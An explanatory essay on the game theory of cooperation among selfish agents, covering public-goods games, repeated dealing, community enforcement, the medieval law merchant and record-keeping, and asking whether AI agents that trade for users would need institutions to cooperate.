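# Can selfish agents cooperate at scale without institutions, and would a society of AI agents keep them?

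## The problem of cooperation among selfish agents

Economists and evolutionary theorists have long asked how very large groups of unrelated agents manage to trade, share costs and keep promises when each agent could gain by cheating. A common answer is that they rely on institutions such as courts, contracts, tax offices and property registers. The answer matters more now that AI agents have begun to buy and sell for their users. If selfish agents can cooperate only because of institutions, AI agents may need them as much as people do. But AI agents may not maintain institutions that depend on human motives, such as anger at cheats or a liking for fair play.

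The trade is still small, but it is growing fast. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of payments on one blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services by itself. By the third quarter of 2026 the running total had passed 138 million, compared with roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025. Most of these payments were for less than ten cents, and some may have been made by ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, described a Mastercard tool that lets consumers' personal AI agents pay retailers and parking tickets. *Agentic Payments* (2026), from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes the market share of such payments as low so far. It also describes agents that choose when and how to pay and need no new human approval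 within their mandate.

Everything economists know about how traders organise themselves comes from studying people. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) treats that record as a sample of one, because software can do things no merchant could, such as copying a skill without copying its original holder's account or contracts.

### Coordination and cooperation

Drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right, as long as they choose the same side. Once they have, a driver who switches alone gains nothing and risks a collision. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by departing alone. Since either side of the road would be an equilibrium, the difficulty is getting everyone to choose the same one, which is called a coordination problem. Solving it takes a signal or a precedent, but little enforcement.

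Cooperation is harder than coordination because it requires agents to contribute when they could gain by cheating. Every household in a village may want a flood wall and agree on where it should go, but each still does best if the others build it. Economists call this a social dilemma: each agent gains by not contributing, though all are better off if everyone contributes than if no one does. Talking helps less here than it does for drivers choosing which side of the road to use, because knowing that the others will build the wall doesn't give a household any more reason to help.

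Property has elements of both. Among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, the owner of the first arrow to pierce an animal controls how the hunters share the meat, according to *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2021). Choosing the last arrow might have worked as well, since the coordination problem is to agree on some rule and avoid fighting over every carcass. But a hungry hunter alone with somebody else's meat gains by eating it, even if he knows whose it is. The economist Adam Smith observed in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, the fifth book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that a thief often gains as much as the owner loses, whereas a man who beats his neighbour gains nothing. To the extent that agents gain by taking, something has to remove that gain, unlike with a pure convention such as driving on the left,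 which drivers already have reason to follow.

### A public-goods game

Economists study the harder problem with the public-goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran, four players get 20 tokens each. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including any who put in nothing. A player who contributes g tokens, in a group that contributes G in total, therefore ends the round with

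20 − g + 0.4 × G

If each player either contributes everything or keeps everything, there are five possible results:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each contributed token returns 0.4 to its giver, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Whatever the others do, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them: 44 instead of 32 if the other three contribute everything, and 20 instead of 8 if they contribute nothing. So the only equilibrium of a single round is for nobody to contribute, which leaves each player with 20 when they could have had 32. With four players, any return per player between a quarter of a token and a whole one gives the same result,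 because the group gains from each contribution and the giver loses.

The problem is worse in larger groups. Suppose the project still returns 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but splits them among a hundred players. A contributor then gets back only 0.016 tokens for each token given. A player who keeps everything while the other ninety-nine contribute ends with 51.68 tokens, and each of the others loses about a third of a token, which they may not notice. In the group of four, each of the others loses 8. Powers and colleagues give an everyday example. When one of five hunters slacks, the chance of a kill drops markedly, for the slacker too, whereas one person's effort in a very large project makes a negligible difference to anyone.

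Fehr and Gächter had people play this game for ten rounds. When the players could not punish one another, contributions fell to very low levels. In the last round, between 53 and 75 percent of the players gave nothing and the rest gave a little, which is close to what the theory predicts for selfish players.

### Who counts as selfish

The theory behind that prediction assumes players who want money for themselves. A wider definition is more useful for AI. A selfish agent is one that cares about other agents' welfare, and about norms, only for their effect on its own goals. Such an agent need not be greedy. Suppose an agent's only goal is to fill the Sahara with pine trees. It would spend its last token on seedlings rather than on its own comfort, but it is still selfish, because a neighbour's ruin matters to it only if the neighbour would have planted pines or cut them down. Playing the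 game above with three strangers, it keeps its tokens, because a whole token buys more seedlings than the 0.4 of a token it would get back by contributing one.

Most AI agents in use today act on someone's behalf. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent acting for a person must put that person's interests first, which makes it behave toward everyone else much as a selfish agent would. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) count a group of AI agents as a society only if each agent can pursue its own interests, or its user's, even against those of the group. A planning program and a reviewing program that work on the same piece of software don't qualify, because neither has any aim apart from their shared task.

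Agents with the same goal may or may not be rivals. Traders who all want to maximise their own profit compete, because each wants the profit for itself. Four agents who all want as many pines as possible planted in the same desert would not compete. Each cares about the total number of trees, regardless of who plants them. A contributed token yields 1.6 tokens for the group and a kept token yields only 1, so each agent contributes all 20. These agents are selfish by the definition, but they face no dilemma, because a dilemma requires selfish agents whose goals conflict.

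Whether real AI agents are selfish is an open question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that although developers build these systems to optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. The selfish agent is useful mainly as a hard case, because cooperation that holds among selfish agents doesn't depend on anyone's good nature. Evidence about people carries over only partly, since Powers and colleagues, like most economists, use "self-interest" to mean pursuing one's own material payoff, which leaves out the pine-planter.

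### Institutions, norms and habits

Suppose the four players meet beforehand and agree to fine anyone who keeps all 20 tokens 15 tokens. If the others contribute, a player who holds back now earns 29 tokens instead of 44. Contributing still earns 32, so a selfish player contributes, as they would with any fine above 12.

The players have made an institution, which is a set of rules that the agents themselves make and that change the payoff of each action, together with whatever enforces those rules. *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2016) describes institutions as games on two levels. In the political game, members of a group bargain over the rules. In the economic game, they hunt, trade or farm under those rules and keep the results. In the *huerta* irrigation districts of Spain, assemblies of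 farmers have decided for a thousand years how much water each farmer may draw, how they share the upkeep and what a rule-breaker pays. The farmers open their sluices far more often than they rewrite the rules. The political game has its own rules, which come from an earlier round of rule-making, and so on back to the laws of physics, which nobody can change.

On this account, an institution includes both the rules and the bargaining that produces them. This matters for property because a group that can make property rules can usually remake them.

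The fine in the example works only if somebody collects it. Collecting it is a nuisance and benefits all four players, so a selfish player would rather leave it to the others. Powers and colleagues argue that self-interested people solved this problem by rewarding whoever does the enforcing, but other researchers dispute this.

Two groups can do the same work under different institutions. Gurney simulated sixteen software route-planners and sixteen exact copies, which completed 64 paid tasks under three sets of rules. One set treated each copy as a new supplier with its own account. Another treated the copy as licensed capacity and paid the original's owner. The third made the copy a successor that took on the original's standing commitment. The routes and finishing times were the same under all three, but the rules changed who owned the copied skill, who owed the work and who got paid. The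 simulation didn't test incentives, so it doesn't show which set of rules would hold up among agents with reasons to cheat.

A norm is looser than an institution. It is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and enforce informally, for example by gossiping about violators or snubbing them. They need never have explicitly agreed on it. A habit doesn't involve other people's expectations at all. Powers and colleagues use marriage to illustrate the difference between a habit and an institution. Many animals are monogamous, but an animal that keeps to one mate is only following its own strategy, which the rest of its species does not enforce. Marriage has rules about who may marry whom, what payments are due and how the marriage may end, and other people enforce them. A village that disapproves of adultery but has no council or court to punish it has a norm.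 The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Customs and taboos can also come out of a political game, and students of cultural evolution often use "institution" for any stable norm, whether or not people bargained over it.

### Group-level adaptations

Some evolutionary theorists explain human cooperation by competition between groups. A group-level adaptation is a trait that spread because groups with it outcompeted other groups, rather than because it benefited individuals within them. The token game shows how this could happen. In a group of three contributors and one keeper, the contributors end with 24 each and the keeper with 44, so keeping spreads within the group, whether by breeding or imitation. But a group of four contributors ends with 128 in total, while a group of four keepers ends with 80. If richer groups grow and displace poorer ones fast enough, contributing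 can spread through the whole population even while it declines within every mixed group.

Many traits benefit a group but spread for other reasons. A farmer who clears a ditch to drain her own field also drains her neighbours' fields. Ditch-clearing spread because it benefited the farmers who did it, and it would have spread even if their neighbours had gained nothing. To identify a group-level adaptation, we need to know how the trait spread, because a benefit to the group is poor evidence on its own.

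Whether AI agents would respect property depends partly on why people do. If people respect property because doing so benefits each of them, a selfish AI agent in the same position has the same reason. If the respect is a group-level adaptation that long competition between groups left in human minds or cultures, an agent without that history may have no selfish reason to respect property, though it might still acquire the attitude from training on human writing.

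### Why markets are no exception

In markets, selfish agents seem to cooperate on an enormous scale without needing institutions. Every day millions of strangers feed one another for gain. Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of their regard to their own interest, not because they are kind.

But Powers and colleagues point out that exchange is also a social dilemma. One side has to hand something over before it gets anything back, and the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does. Without law, a customer could run off with a butcher's meat or, if strong enough, take it by force. A selfish agent will buy rather than rob only when robbing is dangerous or takes too much effort. Exchange for gain therefore requires secure possession and enforceable promises.

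Smith recognized that self-interested people need justice to live together. *Adam Smith's "Tolerable Administration of Justice" and the Wealth of Nations* (Irwin, 2014) gathers passages on this from several of his works. Smith wrote that everyone is free to pursue his own interest as long as he "does not violate the laws of justice", and that even robbers must abstain from robbing one another to have any society among themselves. He called kindness an ornament on the building of society and justice "the main pillar that upholds the whole edifice". In his chapter on the expense of justice, he tied government to property. Hunters whose property is worth no more than two or three days' labour can manage without a magistrate, but people with extensive property cannot. He added that government, so far as it exists to secure property, defends those who have some against those who have none.

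Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about AI agents. Voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law (the law of acting on another's behalf), and people built the institutions that provide these laws with people in mind. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025, AI agents lacked even the identity and registration systems that courts rely on to hold a person or a firm to an agreement.

Smith did allow that people might deal honestly without a judge. In a lecture reprinted in the blog Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 5056* (2025), he remarked that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat his neighbours than he could gain by cheating them. This holds even for a thoroughly selfish dealer, provided that he deals often, word gets around, and he will still be in business tomorrow. AI agents may not meet the last condition. *Commitment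 To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* calls their bare promises "cheap talk" because operators can start and end the agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose.

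## Repeated dealing, and why it weakens as groups grow

Smith's dealer stays honest because he will trade with the same neighbours again. Game theorists have worked out how much he must value that future trade for it to keep him honest, and what changes when there are a thousand traders instead of two.

### Two traders

Suppose two traders meet every day, and each can do the other a favour in which the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 2. If both help, each gains 1 a day. On any single day, though, each would do better by accepting the favour and not returning it. So each adopts what game theorists call a grim trigger, helping until the other fails to help and then never helping again.

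Whether this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. An agent with a δ of 0.9 values a token tomorrow at 0.9 of a token today, and a token the day after at 0.81. The discount factor also covers the chance that the dealing will stop, so a perfectly patient program with a one in ten chance of being shut down each night should act as if its δ were 0.9.

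Let c be the cost of a favour and b its benefit. A trader who always helps gets b − c today and every day after, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets b today and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold is 0.5. The closer the cost is to the benefit, the more patient the traders must be.

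This is the simplest case of the folk theorem, a family of results about agents who meet repeatedly. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) summarises the theorem as showing that rational players can cooperate in a group of any size if they are patient enough and know enough about one another's past behaviour. But never helping is also an equilibrium, and the same kind of threat can sustain pointless or harmful conduct. For example, everyone in a group could burn a token each morning because anyone who refused would be shunned.

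### Larger groups that see everything

The same reasoning applies to the four-player public-goods game. A player who cheats while the others contribute ends the round with 44 tokens instead of 32, but the others then stop contributing and the cheater gets 20 in every round after that. The cheater gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in each later round, so a discount factor of 0.5 is just enough to deter cheating.

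For n players and a project that turns each contributed token into r tokens for the group, the threshold is

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

With r at 1.6, this gives 0.5 for four players and 0.621 for a hundred. The value never exceeds 1/r, or 0.625, however large the group. In a bigger group, a cheat gives up a smaller return on their own contribution, so the gain from cheating rises from 12 tokens towards a limit of 20. The loss from ending the project stays at 12 tokens a round. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* that in some standard models of competing firms, larger groups even need less patience than smaller ones.

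In theory, then, group size alone does not prevent cooperation. A million players need barely more patience than a hundred, provided that every player notices and responds to every failure.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested how people behave when the threshold doesn't change with group size. They put participants into groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and scaled the payoffs so that a player earned the same at every size when everyone cooperated, when nobody did, and when one player alone cooperated or defected. The threshold was 0.5 under two of their payoff tables and two-thirds under the third. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Each game ended at a random moment, after a minute on average, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.998 for each tenth of a second, far above either threshold.

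Pairs cooperated 57 percent of the time and groups of nine only 13 percent. Over the 21 games each person played, pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more. Larger groups did not, and almost all their cooperation usually stopped within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty. A player who is willing to cooperate doesn't know whether the others are too, and one defector is enough to set off a grim trigger. By their formula, in the simplest of the three games, a player in a pair should try cooperating if the other is at least 0.2 percent likely to do so, but in a group of nine, each of the other eight must be at least 45 percent likely to cooperate. This is a coordination problem, since both cooperating and defecting are equilibria, and Boczoń and colleagues (2024) found in a similar experiment that groups coordinated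 better when players could communicate.

The screen showed players what share of their group was cooperating, but in groups of more than two it didn't show who had defected, so players couldn't retaliate against a defector without hurting everyone else. The results for these larger groups therefore show how people fare when they can punish only the whole group. They may do better when they can single out defectors.

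### Slips

The discussion so far assumes that everyone does what they mean to do, but in practice payments fail, messages get lost and people forget. The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow because each would see that his failure meant "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people could never manage it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show that Hume's threat would work for a thousand people if nobody ever made a mistake. A single public alarm triggered whenever anyone fails to contribute is enough for a group of any size, because each member knows that their own failure would trigger it.

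Suppose each player accidentally fails to contribute 1 percent of the time. The chance that nobody makes this mistake in a given round is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of players, which is 90 percent for 10 players, 37 percent for 100 and 0.004 percent for 1,000. With a grim trigger, ten players would cooperate for about ten rounds on average before a mistake ended the project. With a thousand players, a mistake in the first round would almost certainly end it. Since cooperation will almost certainly end whatever any one of the thousand does, each may as well keep their tokens.

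If a group of 1,000 abandoned the project only when more than 20 players failed to contribute, every selfish player would still cheat. About ten players slip in an average round, so accidents alone would end the project about once in 670 rounds. One player's cheating makes the difference only if exactly 20 others slip, which happens about once in 560 rounds. Cooperation gives each player about 12 tokens a round, so even an infinitely patient player can expect only about 8,000 tokens from it in total. Cheating therefore carries an expected loss of about 14 tokens (8,000 divided by 560) and saves nearly 20.

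Raising the limit makes accidental collapse rarer, but it also makes each player's choice less likely to matter. With a limit of 26, the threat deters cheating only among players who discount the next round by less than about one part in three million. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that when a group can only punish all its members together, the patience its members need to cooperate grows exponentially with the group's size.

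### Getting started

Even where cooperation can last, it still has to begin. Evolutionary theorists study how it begins by supposing that nearly everyone defects and that successful strategies spread through breeding or imitation. A lone reciprocator, who helps first and continues only if others do, is left worse off by the first favour, because nobody returns it.

In pairs, this is easy to overcome. If each favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 2 to the receiver, two reciprocators gain 100 each over a hundred days, while a reciprocator paired with a defector loses 1. Reciprocity can spread if reciprocators have about a one in a hundred chance of meeting each other, and a little clustering among relatives could provide that. But Boyd et al. (2014) note that the argument seems to apply to many animals that live in groups, even though reciprocity is very rare among them.

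Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled reciprocators who take part in a joint project and continue only if enough others do. They concluded that reciprocity is likely to evolve only when groups are quite small. If each of the other nine members of a group of ten has an independent one in ten chance of being a reciprocator, the chance that all nine are is one in a billion, and no plausible reward makes up for those odds. The model fits joint projects such as a flood wall better than trade, which mostly takes place between two parties at a time.

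Boyd later helped to qualify this result. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, objected that the earlier models treated each member as an independent draw. In populations divided into groups with little migration, relatives cluster, so some groups contain many reciprocators even when the whole population has few. Boyd and colleagues derived how related the members of a group must be for reciprocity to spread from rarity:

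R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((T − 1) × v/k) − ln(1 − θ)]

Here R is relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Reciprocators keep cooperating as long as at least a share θ of the group does. T is the number of rounds, v is what a cooperator gains per round when the share is exactly θ, and k is what a cooperator loses by cooperating alone. With a thousand rounds and v equal to k, the required relatedness is about 0.015 for a threshold θ of 10 percent, 0.07 for 40 percent and 0.19 for 80 percent. The formula does not include group size.

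Undemanding reciprocators can therefore get started even in large groups, but they also tolerate a lot of free-riding. Boyd and colleagues expect such groups to end up with most members contributing nothing. Their example is American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pays for. They contrast it with the Turkana, East African herders who have no formal coercive institutions but whose men virtually all take part in warfare. They think participation on that scale more likely depends on punishing those who stay at home.

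Cooperation starts more easily among software agents, because a company can release a million reciprocating agents on the same day. The company would still have to keep them cooperating among agents that other companies built.

### Strangers

In a large market, two traders may rarely meet twice. Suppose that 1,000 traders pair off at random every day to exchange the favours described above, and that each remembers only how others have treated them. A trader who cheats then loses only future dealings with that one partner, whom they meet about once in a thousand days. The discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.999. If traders can't recognise one another at all, even this threat disappears.

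The economist Michihiro Kandori found a way around this in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). A community of strangers can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only their own experience. Each trader helps until someone cheats them, and from then on cheats everyone. If defection spreads as fast as possible, the number of defectors doubles each day, and a single cheat leads all 1,000 traders to defect within ten days. A selfish trader who expects this stays honest to avoid destroying the market they depend on.

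The scheme also depends on victims cheating in turn, but someone who has just been cheated may prefer to keep helping, because cheating would speed up the collapse of cooperation. *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of university course notes, explains how Glenn Ellison improved on Kandori's result in 1994. He showed that traders can sustain cooperation whatever the exact payoffs of cheating and being cheated, as long as everyone can see a random number each day. He then showed that traders who are patient enough don't need the random number, and that cooperation survives occasional mistakes.

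Cooperation that survives occasional mistakes may not survive someone who always cheats. Ellison warned that contagion would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected, and he thought it fairly implausible that a large population would have none. The usefulness of community enforcement may also depend on the stakes. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* finds that when information is noisy, community enforcement is efficient for low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job.

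### Bad apples

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved what Ellison had warned about. Suppose each trader has a small, independent chance of being a bad apple who always defects, and traders don't know whom they are facing when they choose. As the market grows, even the rational traders end up defecting almost all the time.

In a market of 10,000 traders where each has a 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, who takes favours without giving any, there will be around a hundred bad apples, though there could easily be 95 or 105. If rational traders usually cooperated, the bad apples would do better than them. A rational trader could get nearly the same payoff by acting like a bad apple. To everyone else, the market would look as if it had one more bad apple, which is well within the normal variation. The others can't respond harshly to such a small difference without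 also responding harshly when it arises by chance. So every rational trader defects.

For favours that take 1 unit from the giver and give 2 to the receiver, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that rational traders in this market cooperate at most about 16 percent of the time. With a million traders, the limit falls to 1.6 percent. Greater patience or better monitoring does not change these limits. Even if traders could see every past action, they could not target a particular person for punishment without knowing whom they were dealing with.

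Recognising people solves part of the problem. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) extended the analysis to players who know one another's identity. Cooperation then depends on whether the others can push a defector's payoff below the population average. People who trade in pairs can do this by refusing to help known cheats while continuing to help everyone else. This doesn't work in a public-goods game, because a flood wall also protects the people who didn't help to build it. Involuntary fines fix this, but allowing members to pay rewards to contributors does not, because the rewards are voluntary too and a player who neither works nor pays still does better than average.

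The distinction matters for AI agents because some of them will always be faulty, hijacked or badly designed. Patient agents that can identify one another could still trade and shut out the bad ones. But to pay for something that benefits everyone, they would need a way to take tokens from an agent that refuses to hand them over.

### Information per head

*Repeated Games with Many Players* gives the most general account of how much a group has to know. Each player chooses an action, and independent chance errors can change its outcome, such as whether the player's contribution arrives. The group then sees a public signal that depends on the outcomes. This signal might be an alarm, a total or a complete list.

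Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal by its channel capacity, C, a quantity from information theory. This is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes, on average, whatever the players do. An on-off alarm carries at most one bit, while a complete list of who contributed carries up to one bit per person.

Their main result is that cooperation is impossible when information per head, C/N, is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. In any equilibrium, the average amount that a player could gain in a single round by departing from it is at most

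√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × K × u

where u is the range of possible payoffs in a round and K depends on how often players slip. When this bound is close to zero, players resist almost no temptation and act nearly as if each round were the last.

The proof starts from the fact that if a player's choice strongly affects the signal, the signal must contain a lot of information about that player. Because the errors are independent, the information about all the players adds up to no more than C. In a large group with a coarse signal, the average player therefore hardly affects what anyone sees. Patience partly makes up for this, since small effects on the signal can lead to large rewards over time, but the proof limits this incentive to what the formula allows.

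The table compares four signals for a million players with a discount factor of 0.99, using the ratio of the discount rate to information per player. This ratio has to be small for cooperation to work.

| What the group learns each round | Information, at most | (1 − δ) × N/C |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone failed to contribute | 1 bit | 10,000 |
| How many people contributed | 20 bits | 500 |
| What a random 1 percent of people did | 10,000 bits | 1 |
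| What each person did | 1,000,000 bits | 0.01 |

These ratios are useful for comparing signals, but we can't use the formula to find exactly where cooperation fails. When players slip 1 percent of the time, K is about 140. With a one-bit alarm and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound doesn't push the average temptation below a tenth of the payoff range until the group has well over a hundred million members. Cooperation may fail in much smaller groups, as it did among the thousand players with the tolerant alarm. The theorem does establish that if the signal stays the same while the group grows a thousandfold, the players' discount rate has to shrink by about the same factor.

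Many familiar signals stay the same as a group grows. Firms in a cartel may see only the market price, and fishers may see only how depleted the fishery is. On eBay or Airbnb, however, each new seller comes with a new rating, so information per head stays roughly constant. It also stays constant among strangers who meet in pairs, since each sees what their partner did, but the information is scattered among people who can't pool it.

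Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If the group checks each player at random with probability C/N and makes the result public, patient players can sustain cooperation as long as (1 − δ) × N × log N/C is close to zero. The two conditions differ only by the factor log N, which is about 14 for a million people, so no other use of the same amount of information can do very much better than random audits.

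Audits work because they let the group punish individuals for their own conduct, which other players' slips can't hide. If the group audits each of the thousand players who slip 1 percent of the time with a 1 percent chance per round, and cuts off anyone found not to have contributed, a cheat saves 20 tokens but has a 1 percent chance of being caught and losing 12 tokens in every later round. A discount factor of about 0.994 is then enough to deter cheating, and the threshold would be much the same for a million players. When the thousand could respond only by abandoning the whole project, they needed a discount factor above 0.9999996.

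Large cartels seem to have learned this. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian maple syrup. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms, as Sugaya and Wolitzky describe. The producers do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war. But the federation has the government's approval, so it is an institution that punishes individuals, not an example of cooperation without institutions.

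A market can need less information when only some of its members are tempted to cheat. If a thousand buyers pay a single seller on the spot, only the seller has a chance to cheat, and a public signal about the quality of the goods can keep the seller honest. One bit may be enough for that signal, however many buyers there are.

The other is that errors may not be independent. When everyone's errors have a common cause, Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit no longer tightens as the group grows. This could apply to AI agents, because many of them run on the same model and may fail in the same way at the same time. If a thousand copies normally contribute or fail together, one that fails alone is easy to notice. How far the results hold when errors are only partly shared is an open question.

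A lack of information about individuals is therefore the main limit on cooperation among selfish agents without institutions. Neighbours in Smith's town picked up this information in the course of ordinary gossip. Software agents leave far more traces than those neighbours did, and anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain. But a payment record does not show whether the seller delivered what the buyer paid for, and it is little use against an agent whose operator can restart it under a new name. Someone has to check the deliveries, keep track of the names and pass the results on to strangers, and a selfish agent will do that work only if it benefits.

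## Records, judges and money: how institutions make honesty pay

### The law merchant

A medieval merchant who bought bad cloth at a fair could complain to a judge, but the seller might already have left for another country, beyond the judge's power. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how such a judge could still help. They built a model of the "law merchant", the commercial law of medieval Europe, in which the judge cannot seize anything. He hears complaints, keeps a list of people who have not paid the damages they owe, and charges traders to consult it.

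The model makes honesty as hard to sustain as possible. No two traders ever meet twice, and nothing a trader does can affect his later partners through a chain of other people, so the contagion that Kandori relied on can't deter him. Two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. Without a judge, everyone cheats in every equilibrium. With one, each round has six steps:

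1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whom the other has cheated may appeal, at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the query in step 1.
4. The judge awards damages of J if the plaintiff was honest and the defendant cheated.
5. The defendant pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J because moving wealth between distant places is expensive.
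6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

Traders with clean records are supposed to query, deal honestly with partners who have also queried and have clean records, appeal if cheated, and pay any damages. Milgrom and colleagues work backwards to see whether selfish traders would do this.

A cheat who refuses to pay damages will never find an honest partner again. If he pays, he earns 1 − Q in every later round, which is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) to him now, where δ is the discount factor. So he pays as long as f(J) is no larger than that. The victim, expecting payment, appeals if J at least covers the cost of the appeal. And a trader who foresees all this stays honest if the damages would cost him at least the α − 1 that he could gain by cheating. The system therefore works when

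(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

Traders need an incentive to check their partners' records. Checking helps to deter cheating against everybody else, so a selfish trader would rather leave it to others. In the model, a trader can appeal only if he checked first. If he didn't, his partner knows he has no recourse and cheats him. Traders need no extra reward for shunning known cheats, because a trader with an unpaid judgment would cheat them anyway.

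These conditions can hold even when cheating is very tempting. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating earns 7 and an honest trade earns 1, the query costs a third of that honest profit, an appeal costs 3, and half of any damages are lost in the transfer. A penalty that costs the cheat 6 cancels his extra gain and leaves the victim with 3, just enough to cover the appeal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is also worth 6, so he is just willing to pay. If the judge raised the penalty to 8, cheats would refuse to pay, victims would stop appealing because they couldn't collect, and the judge would no longer learn who had cheated.

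When everyone follows the rules, nobody appeals or pays damages, so the only running cost is the query fee. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states later took over enforcement partly to avoid this fee, since traders don't need to look up every partner if a court can seize property.

The judge supplies what large groups lack when they rely on repeated dealing alone. A trader needs to learn only one fact about each partner, however many traders there are, and the penalty falls on the cheat instead of the whole market. But the list has to cover most of the places where people trade. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then return to a large one with his rights there intact, and they consider their model's single trading centre a weakness.

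### Judges who take bribes

So far we have assumed that the judge is honest, but he is presumably as selfish as the traders. He could threaten to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader who won't pay him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can sometimes defeat this threat without telling anyone. Each trader expects that a judge who collects one bribe will demand more in every later round, until trading is worth nothing. So the trader refuses to pay, and skips the query and the trade for that round. The judge gets no bribe and loses his share of the fee, so he has no reason to make the threat.

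A trader will refuse to pay a bribe only if his future trade is worth more than he would gain by paying. In the example above, it is worth slightly less. If he pays a very small bribe, he expects no honest trade afterward, so he cheats his partner and leaves with nearly 6.67, which is 7 minus the query fee. If he refuses, he keeps future trade worth only 6. Refusing is better only if his discount factor is above about 0.91, rather than 0.9, so traders must be slightly more patient when the judge may be an extortionist.

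It is harder to stop a judge from selling clean records to real cheats. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner, refuse to pay the new damages and share the proceeds with the judge. The partner would not know that the record was false. If cheats can buy clean records for less than the damages, they stop paying damages. Victims then stop appealing, and traders have no reason to pay for a query. Milgrom and colleagues thought this kind of corruption was the hardest to deter, and they did not solve it.

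### What a record must contain

Keeping a complete history of everyone would take a lot of resources, and much of it would be useless. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) asks how little a record can contain and still support cooperation. It models a very large population in which people meet at random, live for a long time but not forever, and know nothing about a partner except their record, which may contain a few errors.

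Suppose first that a record lists only what its owner did. Refusing to help a known cheat then looks the same as cheating an honest partner. In the exchange of favours from the previous section, helping takes 1 from the giver whether or not the partner helps back, so refusing saves a trader the same amount with either partner and does the same damage to his record. If that damage is serious enough to make him help honest people, it also makes him help cheats. Nobody has a reason to treat cheats differently, so a bad record does its owner no harm and everyone cheats.

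Clark and colleagues worked out when a record of this kind is enough. They set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against someone who cooperates, and l the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. Cooperation requires l to be larger than g, so that traders have more reason to refuse cheats than to refuse honest partners. It also requires either g to be less than 1 or l to be greater than g + g². In the exchange of favours, g and l are both 1, so cooperation fails. These results cover equilibria in which traders strictly prefer to follow the rules and no two traders could both do better by coordinating differently.

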